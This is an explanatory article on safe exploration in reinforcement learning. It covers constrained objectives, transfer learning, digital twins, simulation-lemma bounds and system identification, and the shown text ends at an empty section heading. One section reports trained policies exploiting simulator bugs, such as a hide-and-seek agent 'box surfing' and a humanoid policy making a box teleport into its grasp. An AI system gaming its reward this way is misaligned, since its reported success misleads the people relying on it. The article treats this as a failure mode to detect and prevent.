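# Transfer learning and digital twins for safe exploration and scarce data in reinforcement learning

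## Why trial-and-error learning is dangerous and slow, and what the two remedies offer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program gets better at a task by trying actions and repeating the ones that score well. Many of its famous successes are in games such as backgammon and Go, where a program can lose a million times without causing harm. On a robot or a power grid, a failed attempt can break a machine or injure someone, and every attempt takes real time. One remedy is transfer learning, which reuses what a program learned on a related task. Another is a digital twin, a simulated copy of a particular system on which the program can practise before it acts on the real one.

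OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated test environments for this kind of problem, gives the example of a robot arm in a factory that has to learn to assemble widgets. Many times a second, the arm's computer reads the angle and speed of each joint and the position of the part. These readings are often called the *state*, though strictly they are only an observation, because the true state includes things no sensor measures, such as how worn a gear is. The computer then sends the motors a command, the *action*, and receives a number, the *reward*, which is higher when the part is closer to where it belongs. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. One attempt, from the starting pose until the widget is finished or time runs out, is an *episode*, and the number of decisions in it is the *horizon*. Learning means adjusting the policy to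 maximize the total reward over an episode.

A learner that always repeats the best action it has found so far will never find a better one, so it must sometimes try something unfamiliar. This is called *exploration*, and it makes trial-and-error learning both dangerous and slow.

### What exploring costs

At the start of training the policy is close to random, so a robot arm flails and may hit someone working nearby. A cage or an automatic cut-off solves this for an arm bolted to a factory floor. OpenAI notes that such simple barriers won't always be possible for systems that operate in a wider range of conditions. A car on a public road is an obvious example.

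The danger also continues after early training. Ray, Achiam and Amodei note in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that accompanied Safety Gym, that standard algorithms with neither a store of past trials nor a predictive model of the world must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Once such a learner stops crashing, its new data no longer contain crashes, and nothing in the training preserves what it learned about avoiding them.

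Trial-and-error learning is also slow. Ray and colleagues trained their simplest simulated robots for 10 million steps and a four-legged one for 100 million. The small home-built arm that Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) describe in *Practice Is Not Free* takes about 48 seconds to complete 800 control steps. At that pace, 10 million steps would take a week of nonstop motion, and 100 million would take more than two months. A simulator can run thousands of copies of a robot at once, but a single physical arm has to make its attempts one after another. QT-Opt, a system that learned to grasp objects from camera images, needed months of robot time across a fleet, according to *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on data collection for robots.

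Telrandhe and Sharma had a robot arm practise two tasks that undo each other, putting a cube in a tray and taking it out again, so that in principle nobody has to reset the scene. For every attempt they recorded the time, the distance the joints travelled (a stand-in for wear) and any human rescue. In the first ten-minute session the arm succeeded at six of 11 attempts. The failures took 242 of the 434 seconds of movement, because a failed attempt tends to run until the time cap while a success ends early. In later sessions, 51 minutes in all, the arm succeeded on 79% of attempts under one rule for choosing the next attempt and 66% under another. Failures took 27% and 36% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. Training on demonstrations had already made these policies fairly competent, so an arm learning from nothing would presumably waste a lot more.

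Learning on real hardware can be fast. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a four-legged robot that learns to walk from scratch in about an hour of physical experience with either of two quite different algorithms. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that a quadruped using the DayDreamer system learned to recover from falls, stand and walk in an hour. Some newer methods for handling objects need only minutes on a single robot, though *Mulligan* notes that they start from a narrow range of positions.

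But the hour of exploration is acceptable because the Open Ant's mistakes do very little harm. The robot weighs 1.2 kilograms, draws its power from a wall socket and has a 3D-printed body and legs, and its designers built it to withstand the wear of exploration. A faster algorithm reduces the number of mistakes on a machine like this, but it doesn't make each one less harmful. An hour of exploring is still too long for a system in which even a minute of bad behavior is unacceptable.

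Some teams have a person take over when the robot gets into trouble. This helps, but the person then becomes the bottleneck. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, list fatigue, slow reactions and cost among the reasons such supervision limits how long training can run. *WorldSample* (2026) names the cost of physical trial and error as the fundamental bottleneck in robot manipulation, even for methods that add human help and previously collected data.

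### Putting a limit on harm

Subtracting a fine from the reward can discourage harm, but nobody can calculate the right fine before training. In OpenAI's example, a self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, the car will learn to drive recklessly because it earns more that way, even after paying the fines. If the fine is too severe, the car may not learn to drive at all. The alternative is to choose an acceptable collision rate and let the training procedure raise the fine until the car meets it.

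The mathematical form of this idea is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which researchers usually credit to a 1999 book by Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. ("Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.) The constrained version adds a second number at each step, the *cost*, which is charged for harmful events and kept separate from the reward. Write r_t and c_t for the reward and cost at step t, π for the policy and T for the horizon. Then

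J(π) = the expected value of r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T

J_C(π) = the expected value of c_1 + c_2 + … + c_T

and the problem is to find the π that makes J(π) as large as possible subject to J_C(π) ≤ d. The number d is the *cost limit*, and a person has to choose it.

A lot hangs on the word "expected", which means averaged over all the ways an episode could go. In their experiments Ray and colleagues charged a cost of 1 for each step with an unsafe interaction, ran episodes of 1,000 steps and set d at 25. Now imagine a policy that gets through 39 episodes without a single unsafe step and spends the whole of the fortieth in collision. Its average cost is 1,000 divided by 40, which is exactly 25, so it passes. A limit on the average permits an occasional disaster as long as the quiet days pay for it. (The costs in these experiments also took no account of severity: brushing against an obstacle for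 one step cost as much as ramming it.)

Many papers use a discounted version, which multiplies a cost at step t by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. This is mathematically convenient, but it makes the limit looser for harm late in an episode. With γ at 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth as much as one at the start.

Ray and colleagues list several stricter limits. A chance constraint caps the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some level. Another constraint limits the average cost of the worst few percent of episodes. The policy with the disastrous fortieth episode would fail both if the limits were at all strict, since its worst 5% of episodes have an average cost of 500. One can also set a separate limit in every state. However, rare events are hard to measure. Checking that fewer than one episode in a hundred goes badly wrong takes hundreds of episodes,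 and real episodes are scarce.

Meeting even the average limit can mean giving up most of the reward. Across the 18 Safety Gym environments with hazards, Ray and colleagues compared PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, with a version that adjusts its own safety penalty. The adjusted version's final excess over the cost limit was less than 3% of plain PPO's, but it earned only 24% of the reward. On the four-legged robot, it earned essentially no reward. Those results date from 2019 and the algorithms have improved since, but the conflict between reward and cost is built into the tasks.

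A critic could also object that a constraint covers only the harms someone thought to include, so constraints just move the problem of specifying good behaviour elsewhere. Ray and colleagues reply that people can train cost functions on human judgements, just as they train reward functions. They also conjecture that a rule such as "do not strike a human" should carry over from one job to the next far more easily than instructions for assembling widgets.

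### Safe at the end, or safe all the way through

The formula above constrains only the final policy, not the thousands of intermediate policies the learner tries during training. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) notes that the constraint has to hold at the end of learning, and that exploration without special care may violate it before then. This hardly matters when the policy is trained in a simulator, but the arm on the factory floor can hit people while it tries out intermediate policies.

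*Safe exploration* means trying unfamiliar actions to learn while keeping harm within a stated limit throughout. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) formalises this as J_C(π_n) ≤ d for every episode n, not just the last, where π_n is the policy used in that episode, J_C measures its harm and d is the limit. This definition allows the policy to perform poorly during learning as long as it stays safe.

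Ray and colleagues use a looser measure, the total cost of a training run divided by its total number of steps. With their numbers, a run is acceptable if at most 2.5% of its steps are unsafe, which allows 250,000 unsafe steps in a run of 10 million. They acknowledge that a run whose cost varies widely can get the same score as a steady one. "Safe exploration" can therefore mean very different guarantees, so it helps to check which one a given paper uses. Even Wendl and colleagues' version bounds an average for each episode's policy, so it doesn't rule out a rare catastrophe either.

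An earlier approach, from Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), set no cost limits and instead treated exploration as safe if the learner could get back to where it came from. The method first computes the best policy for returning, then explores only where that policy is reliable enough. The appeal is that every mistake is reversible. Ray and colleagues object that the rule also forbids good actions that are irreversible. For example, the widget arm can't undo gluing two parts together, even though that is its job.

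### Taking the trials elsewhere

*Transfer learning* means using knowledge from one task, the *source task*, to learn another, the *target task*, faster or better. For the widget arm, the source task might be assembling last year's widget. Transfer is meant to let a learner reach a given level of reward on the target task in fewer real trials, and so with fewer harmful ones, than if it started from nothing. Bozinovski and Fulgosi published a paper on transfer in neural-network training in 1976, and by 1981 experiments on images of letters had shown that transfer can hurt as well as help. When it leaves the learner worse off than starting from nothing, it is called *negative transfer*.

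A *simulator* is any program that predicts what the real system would do in response to an action. The term *digital twin* is more contested, and several experts told the US National Academies that no common definition exists. In *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), the National Academies define it as a virtual representation that mimics a particular system, is continually updated with data from it, can make predictions and informs decisions about it. Measurements from the real system must correct the model, and the model's predictions must change what people or controllers do with the system. A twin in this strict sense is "more than just simulation and modeling". Robotics papers often use the term loosely for any careful simulator of one particular robot or room, even one never updated after it was built.

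The strict sense of "digital twin" is closer to the term's original purpose. The name emerged around 2010 from NASA technology planning co-led by John Vickers and built on earlier work by Grieves on managing products through their life cycle, though weather forecasters had long been correcting numerical models with fresh measurements. In *The Digital Twin Paradigm for Future NASA and U.S. Air Force Vehicles* (2012), Glaessgen and Stargel argued that future craft would be lighter and bear heavier loads for longer. The usual certification methods, which relied on material statistics and assumed that tests resemble service, would probably be inadequate, so they wanted a model that followed one vehicle through its life. Training a policy inside such a model is a later use, but ageing matters there too, because a robot arm's gears wear and a simulator that is never updated still describes the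 arm as it was when it was measured.

However good the model, it will differ from the real thing. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between how the simulator and the real system respond to the same actions. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, measure the main part of it by taking the situations that arise on the real robot and averaging the distance between what the simulator predicts will happen next and what does happen. A second part compares simulated with real sensor readings. They distinguish all this from the *performance gap*, the difference between the reward a given policy earns in simulation and the reward it earns in reality. The two can come apart, because a policy that tolerates the differences may do well despite a sizeable sim-to-real gap. (A small performance gap is no achievement in itself, since a policy that fails equally badly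 in both places has none.)

Training in a simulator and then acting in the world is a form of transfer, with the simulated task as the source and the real one as the target, so the two remedies overlap a good deal. Simulation makes the source task harmless and fast. A learner can crash as often as it needs to, and As, Qu and colleagues (2025) note in *SPiDR*, a paper on safe transfer from simulators, that modern simulators compress hours of real experience into minutes on a consumer graphics card. A digital twin is meant to let the learner make its dangerous mistakes in simulation, so that the first policy run on the real system already keeps within the cost limit. However, As, Qu and colleagues warn that the sim-to-real gap can make a policy break the limit as soon as it is deployed.

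Wendl and colleagues used a physics-based simulator to train a cautious policy for a remote-controlled race car. The task was to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The car then continued learning on a real track, with the cautious policy ready to take over whenever the predicted cost got too high. The car stayed within its cost limit throughout all five repetitions, and by the end it earned roughly twice the reward of the policy trained only in simulation.

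A toy car is relatively easy to simulate because its physics is well understood. Ray and colleagues expected in 2019 that useful simulators would be hard to make for very complex systems or those built around people, and that training would have to move into the real world. The size of a simulator's errors, and whether they occur where the policy needs accuracy, determine how much harm and data collection the two remedies avoid and how much they only postpone until the policy runs on the real system.

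## Working out how accurate the simulator has to be

How accurate a simulator has to be depends mainly on the length of the task. An error that barely matters over ten decisions can ruin a policy over a thousand, because one wrong step leads to states where later steps go wrong too. A standard theorem, the *simulation lemma*, quantifies this effect by bounding the reward a policy can lose when it moves to the real system, given the error in a single simulated step. Kearns and Singh published the best-known version in 2002, and *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof.

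### From one wrong step to a whole episode

Suppose the widget arm is holding a part and its computer sends a particular command. The part slips with probability 0.030 on the real arm and 0.029 in the simulator. The *total variation distance* between two sets of probabilities is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, which here is 0.001.

The lemma assumes that this distance is at most ε for every state and action. It also assumes that the simulator and the real system have the same starting state and reward rule, and that the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. The total reward in an episode with horizon H is therefore at most H.

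The first half of the proof takes a single policy and runs it in both places. Let D_h be the largest difference, over all states, between the reward the policy collects from step h onward in the simulator and what it collects on the real system. Two things contribute to D_h. With probability at most ε the simulator moves to a wrong next state, which changes the remaining reward by at most H. And even from the right next state, later steps can go wrong, which adds at most D_{h+1}. So

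D_h ≤ εH + D_{h+1}

No reward remains after the last step, so D_{H+1} = 0, and adding up the H steps gives D_1 ≤ H²ε. One factor of H is the number of steps at which the simulator can be wrong, and the other is the most reward that an error at any one step can affect.

The second half compares two policies. Let π* be the best policy for the real system and π_sim the best policy in the simulator, and write J_real and J_sim for the expected total reward in each place. The loss from using the wrong one splits into three differences:

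J_real(π*) − J_real(π_sim) = [J_real(π*) − J_sim(π*)] + [J_sim(π*) − J_sim(π_sim)] + [J_sim(π_sim) − J_real(π_sim)]

The first and last brackets each compare the same policy in the simulator and the real system, so each is at most H²ε. The middle bracket can't be positive, because π_sim is the best policy in the simulator. The loss is therefore at most 2H²ε.

### How demanding the formula is

A simulator with ε = 0.001 would be remarkably good. Over 10 steps, the policy would lose at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. Over 100 steps, it could lose up to 20 out of 100. Over 1,000 steps, the bound on the loss is 2,000, which guarantees nothing because the policy can't lose more than 1,000.

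The formula also gives the accuracy needed to guarantee a loss of at most L, which is ε ≤ L/(2H²). If L is a fraction f of the maximum reward, this becomes ε ≤ f/(2H), so a task ten times as long needs a simulator ten times as accurate. To guarantee a loss of at most 5% over an 800-step run of Telrandhe and Sharma's home-built arm, the simulator can misplace at most about one part in 32,000 of the probability at each step.

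Part of this severity comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual argument charges a fresh ε of misplaced probability at every step, until the total passes 100%, which is impossible. They track the overlap instead. After t steps, the simulated and real probabilities still agree on a share of at least (1−ε)^t, and reward is at risk only in the rest. For a single policy this gives a difference of at most

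H − (1 − (1−ε)^H)/ε

and doubling it covers the choice of the wrong policy, as before.

| Horizon H | Largest possible reward | Loss at ε = 0.001, by 2H²ε | Loss at ε = 0.001, by Lobel and Parr's bound | ε needed for a 5% loss, by 2H²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 9.6 | 0.00025 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | no guarantee | 735 | 0.000025 |

The sharper bound does give a guarantee at 1,000 steps, but nobody would want to deploy a policy that may lose 735 points out of 1,000. For small losses, the sharper bound roughly doubles the error the simulator can have.

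Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches the sharper bound for a single policy, so nobody can improve on that bound without further assumptions. Suppose the widget arm's gripper earns 1 point for every step it holds a part. In the simulator it never drops the part. The real gripper has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dropping it at each step and can't pick it up again. Over 1,000 steps, the simulated reward is 1,000 and the real reward averages 632. The simulator is off by 0.1% per step, but the real reward is more than a third lower because the gripper can't recover from a drop.

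### The same calculation for safety costs

A similar formula limits how far the real cost of a policy can exceed its simulated cost. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, write it for costs discounted by γ at each step:

gap = c_max/(1−γ) × (ε₀ + γε_T/(1−γ))

Here c_max is the largest cost a single step can incur, so c_max/(1−γ) is the largest possible total discounted cost. The term ε₀ is the total variation distance between the simulated and real starting states, and ε_T is the distance between simulated and real transitions, averaged over the situations the policy meets in the simulator. The formula has no factor of 2 because it applies to one policy and involves no comparison with a better one.

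With c_max = 1, γ = 0.99, identical starting states and ε_T = 0.001, the gap is 100 × 0.099, or 9.9. If the cost limit is 25, an engineer has to get the policy's simulated cost down to 15.1 or less to be sure that its real cost stays within the limit. At ε_T = 0.003 the gap is 29.7, so even a policy with zero simulated cost isn't guaranteed to stay within the limit. Starting states matter less, since the gap grows by only 1 if one real episode in a hundred begins with the part in a position that the simulator never produces (ε₀ = 0.01).

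Tangri and Calliess note that a gap between the simulator and the real system makes a policy harder to certify only when the simulator is optimistic, meaning that it understates the cost. If it overstates the cost, the real system is safer than it appeared in training. Across all possible policies, the two kinds of error may well be about equally common, but they may not be for the trained policy, because training doesn't pick a policy at random.

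### Why training finds the errors

Suppose an engineer has ten policies, each truly worth a reward of 5, and a simulator that estimates each reward with an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the engineer keeps the policy with the highest simulated reward, that reward will be about 6.5 on average. With a thousand policies, it will be about 8.2. The chosen policy is still worth 5 on the real system. The simulator is right on average across all the policies, but its estimate for the chosen one is far too high because picking the highest estimate favors policies whose rewards are overestimated.

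Real policies also differ in how good they are, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. If the true values vary as widely as the errors do, about half of the lead is real. The best-looking of a thousand policies would then appear to be worth 9.6 but actually be worth 7.3, which is still much better than a policy picked at random. Choosing by simulated value becomes unreliable when the policies are about equally good and the simulator's errors are large.

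Training also goes further than choosing among random candidates, because each update changes the policy in whatever direction raises the simulated reward. If a small change exploits a simulator error a little, the next update exploits it more. When a policy relies on a false prediction, the simulator adds a success to the training data, whereas the real system would add a failure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the learner "an optimizer over the simulator" and warns that it may discover a bug before any human does.

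Good average accuracy doesn't prevent this. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) criticizes the standard practice of fitting a simulator to data by minimizing its one-step prediction error. This keeps errors small where data are plentiful, but it doesn't protect against a policy that heads for regions where the errors are large.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formalizes this point for systems with finitely many states and actions. It defines a simulator as exploitable if some policy A beats policy B in the simulator while B beats A on the real system. Apart from degenerate cases, a simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the real system does. This holds even among policies close to the best, so excluding the obviously bad ones doesn't help.

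A wrong order matters little if the two policies are nearly equal, so the paper also gives a condition that rules out large reversals. In a reversal larger than τ, one policy is better by more than τ in one setting, and the other is better by more than τ in the other setting. This can't happen if the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is below √(τ/ε), which is about 32 steps when ε = 0.001 and τ = 1. As in the simulation lemma, the allowed error shrinks with the square of the horizon, so a horizon four times as long needs a sixteenth of the error.

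### Learners that exploited their simulators

Some faults are programming mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists common ones in simulators of drones and communication networks, such as queues that keep their contents from one episode to the next, movement updates that run twice per step, and throughput computed from the data offered to the network instead of the data delivered. With that last mistake, a policy could presumably score well by flooding the network. The book advises first running simple scripted policies, including one that does nothing and one known to be bad. If these produce impossible numbers, the simulator is broken.

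Researchers who evolved robot controllers in simulation were writing about this problem by 1995. A famous later case is the hide-and-seek game that Baker and colleagues published in 2020, in which the players learned to use bugs in the game's physics. In "box surfing", a seeker climbed onto a box and moved it from on top, which carried the seeker over the hiders' walls. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the game among its 26 stories of unexpected machine behavior.

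The recent cases mostly involve *world models*, which are simulators that consist of a neural network trained to predict what happens next. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a Unitree G1 humanoid robot that had to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. Inside the world model, the policy learned to move the hand into a lifting pose, which made the box teleport into its grasp. The researchers corrected the fault by running this policy on the real robot and retraining the model on recordings of the results. That repair is sensible when the worst outcome is a missed grasp, but it relies on real-world trials, which the simulator was supposed to replace for systems that mustn't fail even once.

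*DexWAC* (2026), a system for robot hands, adapted its world model with only 50 real recordings per task. Training in the model raised average success from 65.5% to 67.75%. The paper warns that as this training continues, the policy may increasingly favor physically impossible outcomes that score well. It finds the problem especially pronounced when the system generates several proposals and keeps the one with the highest predicted score, the same effect as in the earlier example of the ten policies. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes the same danger for world models that predict video, where the policy learns something false from a hallucinated success.

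*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) is the most thorough recent test. Singh rebuilt a published world model of the four-legged robot ANYmal D, trained policies inside many versions of it, and then ran them in a conventional physics simulation that stood in for the real robot. In one set of tests the policies fell in all 80 episodes, although the rate of falls inside the world models had been at most 0.2%. The recording available for training holds 200 seconds of walking, with no falls for a model to learn from.

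Singh also compared 18 copies of the original world model after extra training on data from the physics simulation. All 18 predicted that simulation better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead. But 13 produced policies that failed, while the original produced policies that walked. The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground and includes no hardware tests, so the proportions may not carry over to other systems. It is still strong evidence against choosing between simulators on prediction error alone.

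Simulator faults can also make a good policy look bad. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examined tasks in which a robot puts objects into thin-walled containers, and found that PhysX, a widely used physics engine, registered contacts that did not exist. After a repair, one policy succeeded in 98 of 100 attempts, up from 89. In another benchmark, the same audit found objects that stuck to an open gripper. That fault could easily help a policy during training, and the policy might never learn to close the gripper.

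### When the bounds are too pessimistic

The simulation lemma describes the worst case. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct such a case, in which direct transfer fails, but many tasks don't need nearly as accurate a simulator.

One reason is that the lemma uses the largest error in any state, including states the policy never visits. A simulator of the widget arm can be very inaccurate about what happens when the arm swings behind its own base, and this won't matter if the arm never goes there. The cost formula already accounts for this by averaging over visited situations. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives another version of the lemma, which adds together the simulator's error on the data used to build it and a term for how far the new policy departs from the policy that collected those data. The guarantee from this version stays useful if the new policy departs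 only slightly from the earlier one.

However, training changes the policy and the states it visits, so a simulator error that was harmless at the start can matter later. A simulator that is accurate wherever its own best policy goes may also make a better policy look worse. The first bracket in the proof concerns π*, the best policy in the real system. If the simulator wrongly shows π* failing, training will never choose it.

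The lemma also ignores feedback. It treats every departure from the predicted path as potentially permanent, like the dropped part. But a policy that reads its sensors many times a second can often correct a small deviation before it grows. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) has a bound that can reflect this. It measures error by the *Wasserstein distance*, which is roughly how far one would have to move the predicted outcomes to turn them into the real ones. If each step adds an error of at most Δ and multiplies the existing error by at most K, then after n steps the error is at most

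Δ × (1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1))

With K = 0.9, this never exceeds 10Δ, however long the episode lasts. With K = 1.1, it exceeds 130,000Δ after 100 steps. A robot that settles back after a push is like the first case, and one balancing on a narrow edge is like the second.

The Wasserstein distance also avoids a problem with total variation. If a joint ends up at 30.01 degrees and the simulator always predicts exactly 30, the Wasserstein distance is 0.01 degrees, but the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, because the two angles never match exactly. The simulation lemma then gives no useful bound for a simulator that most engineers would consider very accurate.

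One class of feedback-controlled systems has a much better guarantee. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, study linear systems with noisy sensors and a policy trained to do well on the worst member of a family of simulators. Their bound on the loss grows roughly with the square root of the horizon, so going from 100 steps to 10,000 multiplies it by about 10, while 2H²ε would grow by a factor of 10,000. The result requires that the system be stable without control and that one of the simulators in the family match the real system. The second condition is hard to meet because real machines tend to have some friction or flexing that no setting of the simulator reproduces.

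Finally, some tasks tolerate imprecision. If the widget drops into a funnel-shaped socket, an error of a few millimeters in the arm's position doesn't change the reward. For training, the simulator has to rank policies correctly. A simulator that makes every motion 10% too slow gets all the rewards wrong, but the best policy in it may still be the best one in reality.

### Why ε is seldom known

This would be more useful if engineers could look up ε for their simulator. Wagenmaker and colleagues assume only that ε exists, not that anyone knows its value.

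Measuring the simulator's error directly is nearly impossible. Estimating a slip probability of about 3% with a standard error of 0.001 takes about 29,000 trials, all from the same state and with the same command. Those trials cover only one combination of state and action, while the lemma depends on the error at the worst combination. A physical system has infinitely many combinations, and the worst may well be among the dangerous ones, which people avoid testing. Ordinary operating data don't fill this gap, because they come from a policy that avoids danger.

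An obvious substitute for measuring the simulator's error is to have the simulator estimate it. A common method is to train several networks on the same data and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Some training methods also penalize the policy wherever the networks disagree. In Singh's audit, the disagreement ranked errors well by size, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, but it greatly understated how large they were. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the roughly 68% expected from a sound estimate. Using those estimates in the cost formula in place of a measured error would have made the safety margin far too small.

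Short-range checks can also mislead. Singh trained some models to predict only the next step and others to predict eight steps ahead from their own output. The next-step models were more accurate at one step, but after 100 steps, or two seconds of walking, their error was 2.6 times as large as the others'. Deleting 30% of a model's connections left 90% of its predictive skill at one step but only 39% at two seconds. A policy in training uses the simulator over the longer stretch, so the simulator's error needs to be checked over that stretch.

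Singh found another promising check, though only in a secondary test. It takes a policy that already walks and runs it inside each candidate simulator. The policy's performance there was a good predictor of which simulators would produce policies that could walk. The check doesn't require a value for ε, but it can only be used once a working policy exists.

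## Building, calibrating and updating the digital twin

An engineer can build a digital twin of the widget arm by programming the physics, scanning the workplace with a camera, or training a neural network on recordings of the arm at work. All three approaches need measurements from the real arm. The easiest measurements to collect come from ordinary, safe operation, so the twin tends to be least accurate near the failures that matter most for safety.

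### Three ways to build a twin

A *physics engine* computes motion from equations. Every few milliseconds of simulated time, it adds up the forces on each part, works out which surfaces touch and updates each part's position. The engineer supplies the shapes, masses and friction coefficients. Because Newton's laws also hold at speeds nobody has tested, an engine can often predict motions far outside the data used to set it up. Engines are least accurate with contact and soft materials. Most treat a robot arm's links as perfectly rigid and reduce the friction between two surfaces to one or two numbers, and a cable or a bag of clothes takes far more work to model than a metal part. The blog post *robot future* grants that policies trained this way work on real robots, but only "at extreme cost in human science and engineering effort".

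Reconstructing a scene from video saves much of the modeling work. *Gaussian splatting*, a technique from 2023, represents a scene as many small, translucent, colored blobs. Software adjusts each blob's position, size, color and opacity until images rendered from the camera's positions match the video. The scene then looks nearly photographic from new viewpoints too, which helps to train a policy that acts on camera images. But the blobs have no mass, and a closed box looks the same whether it's full or empty. Before the simulated arm can push anything, someone has to divide the scene into objects and give each one a solid shape, a weight and a friction coefficient. A physics engine then moves the shapes, and the blobs move with them. Errors in the shapes, weights or friction coefficients can make the twin behave wrongly even when it looks right. The twin also has visual faults, such as missing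 surfaces where the camera never saw the back of an object, and shadows that stay put when an object moves.

World Labs, which sells simulation tools, combines generated 3D scenes with robot simulation. Its *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes capturing the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task. The company then sends the same sequence of commands to the real and simulated robots and compares the results. This test is demanding because neither robot can use feedback to correct a deviation, but it covers only the motions chosen for replay.

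A world model has no equations of motion to write down. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, trained policies for a two-armed robot inside one. The robot had to sort bricks from a moving conveyor belt, pack clothes into a backpack and zip it up, and close a box around a cup. One network in the world model takes recent camera images and a short sequence of proposed movements, and generates the images that the cameras would record next. Another network scores each image by how far the task has progressed. The policy's credit for a sequence of movements is

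average score of the predicted images − score of the current image

so the policy can learn from partial progress, and the model never has to simulate a whole task. Each simulated attempt starts from a real recorded moment and runs for at most two sequences, because errors build up in generated video. This keeps the horizon inside the simulator very short.

On the real robot, the policies succeeded in 85% of attempts at sorting bricks, 85% at packing the backpack and 95% at closing the box. The best of five other methods reached 50%, 50% and 60%. Training still needed real recordings. In separate tests on the bricks, the success rate was 5% when recordings made up a tenth of the training data, 50% when they made up six-tenths and 30% when they made up nine-tenths. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model can predict physically implausible events in rare situations.

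These simulators are digital twins in the strict sense only if measurements from the real system continually correct them. Further training on new recordings corrects a world model, while corrections to a physics engine usually start with a few parameters.

### Fitting a number, and finding that no number fits

Working out a simulator's unknown numbers from recorded behavior is called *system identification*. Suppose the widget arm slides blocks across a level table, and the twin needs the coefficient of friction μ, which is the friction force divided by the block's weight. Friction slows the block at a constant rate μg, where g is 9.81 m/s². A block with starting speed v therefore stops after a distance d = v²/(2μg), which gives

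μ = v²/(2gd)

A block sliding at 2 m/s stops in 0.51 m, so μ = 4/(2 × 9.81 × 0.51) = 0.40. If the distance measurement could be off by 5 cm in either direction, the true distance lies between 0.46 and 0.56 m, and μ lies between about 0.36 and 0.44. For a block at 3 m/s, the twin would then predict a stopping distance anywhere from 1.04 to 1.26 m. More slides help. If the errors are independent, averaging 25 measurements cuts the typical error to a fifth, which narrows the range for μ to about 0.39 to 0.41. (The remaining range is useful too, because training can vary the friction within it.)

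A whole arm has dozens of such numbers, so a computer searches for the set that best fits the recordings. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, gives the general form:

e* = the e that minimizes Σ_t |x_real(t+1) − f_sim(x_real(t), u(t), e)|²

Here x_real(t) is the real state at step t, u(t) is the command, e is the list of unknown numbers and f_sim is the simulator's prediction of the next state. Each term in the sum starts from the real state, so the fit favors accuracy one step ahead. Given Singh's results, it makes sense to fit longer stretches as well.

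Now suppose the table has a wet patch with a friction coefficient of 0.10, beginning 0.6 m from where the blocks start. Blocks at 2 m/s stop before they reach it, so every measurement still gives 0.40 and the twin appears accurate. A block at 3 m/s enters the patch at about 2.1 m/s and, if the patch is long enough, stops after 2.8 m, whereas the twin predicted 1.15 m.

No single value of μ fits all the slides, because the slow ones require 0.40 and the fast one requires 0.16. A compromise of 0.25 gives stopping distances of 0.82 m for the slow slides and 1.83 m for the fast one, both wrong. The original uncertainty about μ was a *wrong parameter* problem, which more measurements of the same kind reduced. Because the wet patch is *missing physics*, more slow slides would only make the engineer more confident in a twin that fails at 3 m/s. A fitted value that changes with the conditions, as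 μ does here with speed, is a useful warning sign of missing physics.

The engineer can add a wet region to the twin if someone thinks of it. The Stanford notes also describe a more flexible repair, a *residual model*, usually a neural network trained to predict the difference between the simulator's output and the real outcome. Nobody has to identify the missing effect, but the model needs data from the conditions where the effect appears.

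Missing physics can also distort the parameters that the twin does include. Mendez, Schena and colleagues (2026) deliberately set up such a case in *Reinforcement Twinning with Twin-Guided Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification*. Their "real" system was a simulation of air flowing past three devices in a row, a simplified model of a wind farm. Interaction between the devices roughly halves the effective strength of the two downstream ones, but the twin has no term for this. When fitted to 50 runs, the twin estimated the rate at which the flow recovers its speed as 0.8, the highest value the search allowed, although the true value was 0.5. The twin's squared error was almost eight times as large with all the true values as with the fitted ones.

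The incorrect value improved the predictions because it partly compensated for the missing interaction. An engineer who measured the recovery rate separately and entered the correct value would have made this twin's predictions worse. A fitted parameter therefore isn't necessarily a measurement of anything, and there's no reason to expect the compensation to work under other conditions.

### Training the twin and the controller together

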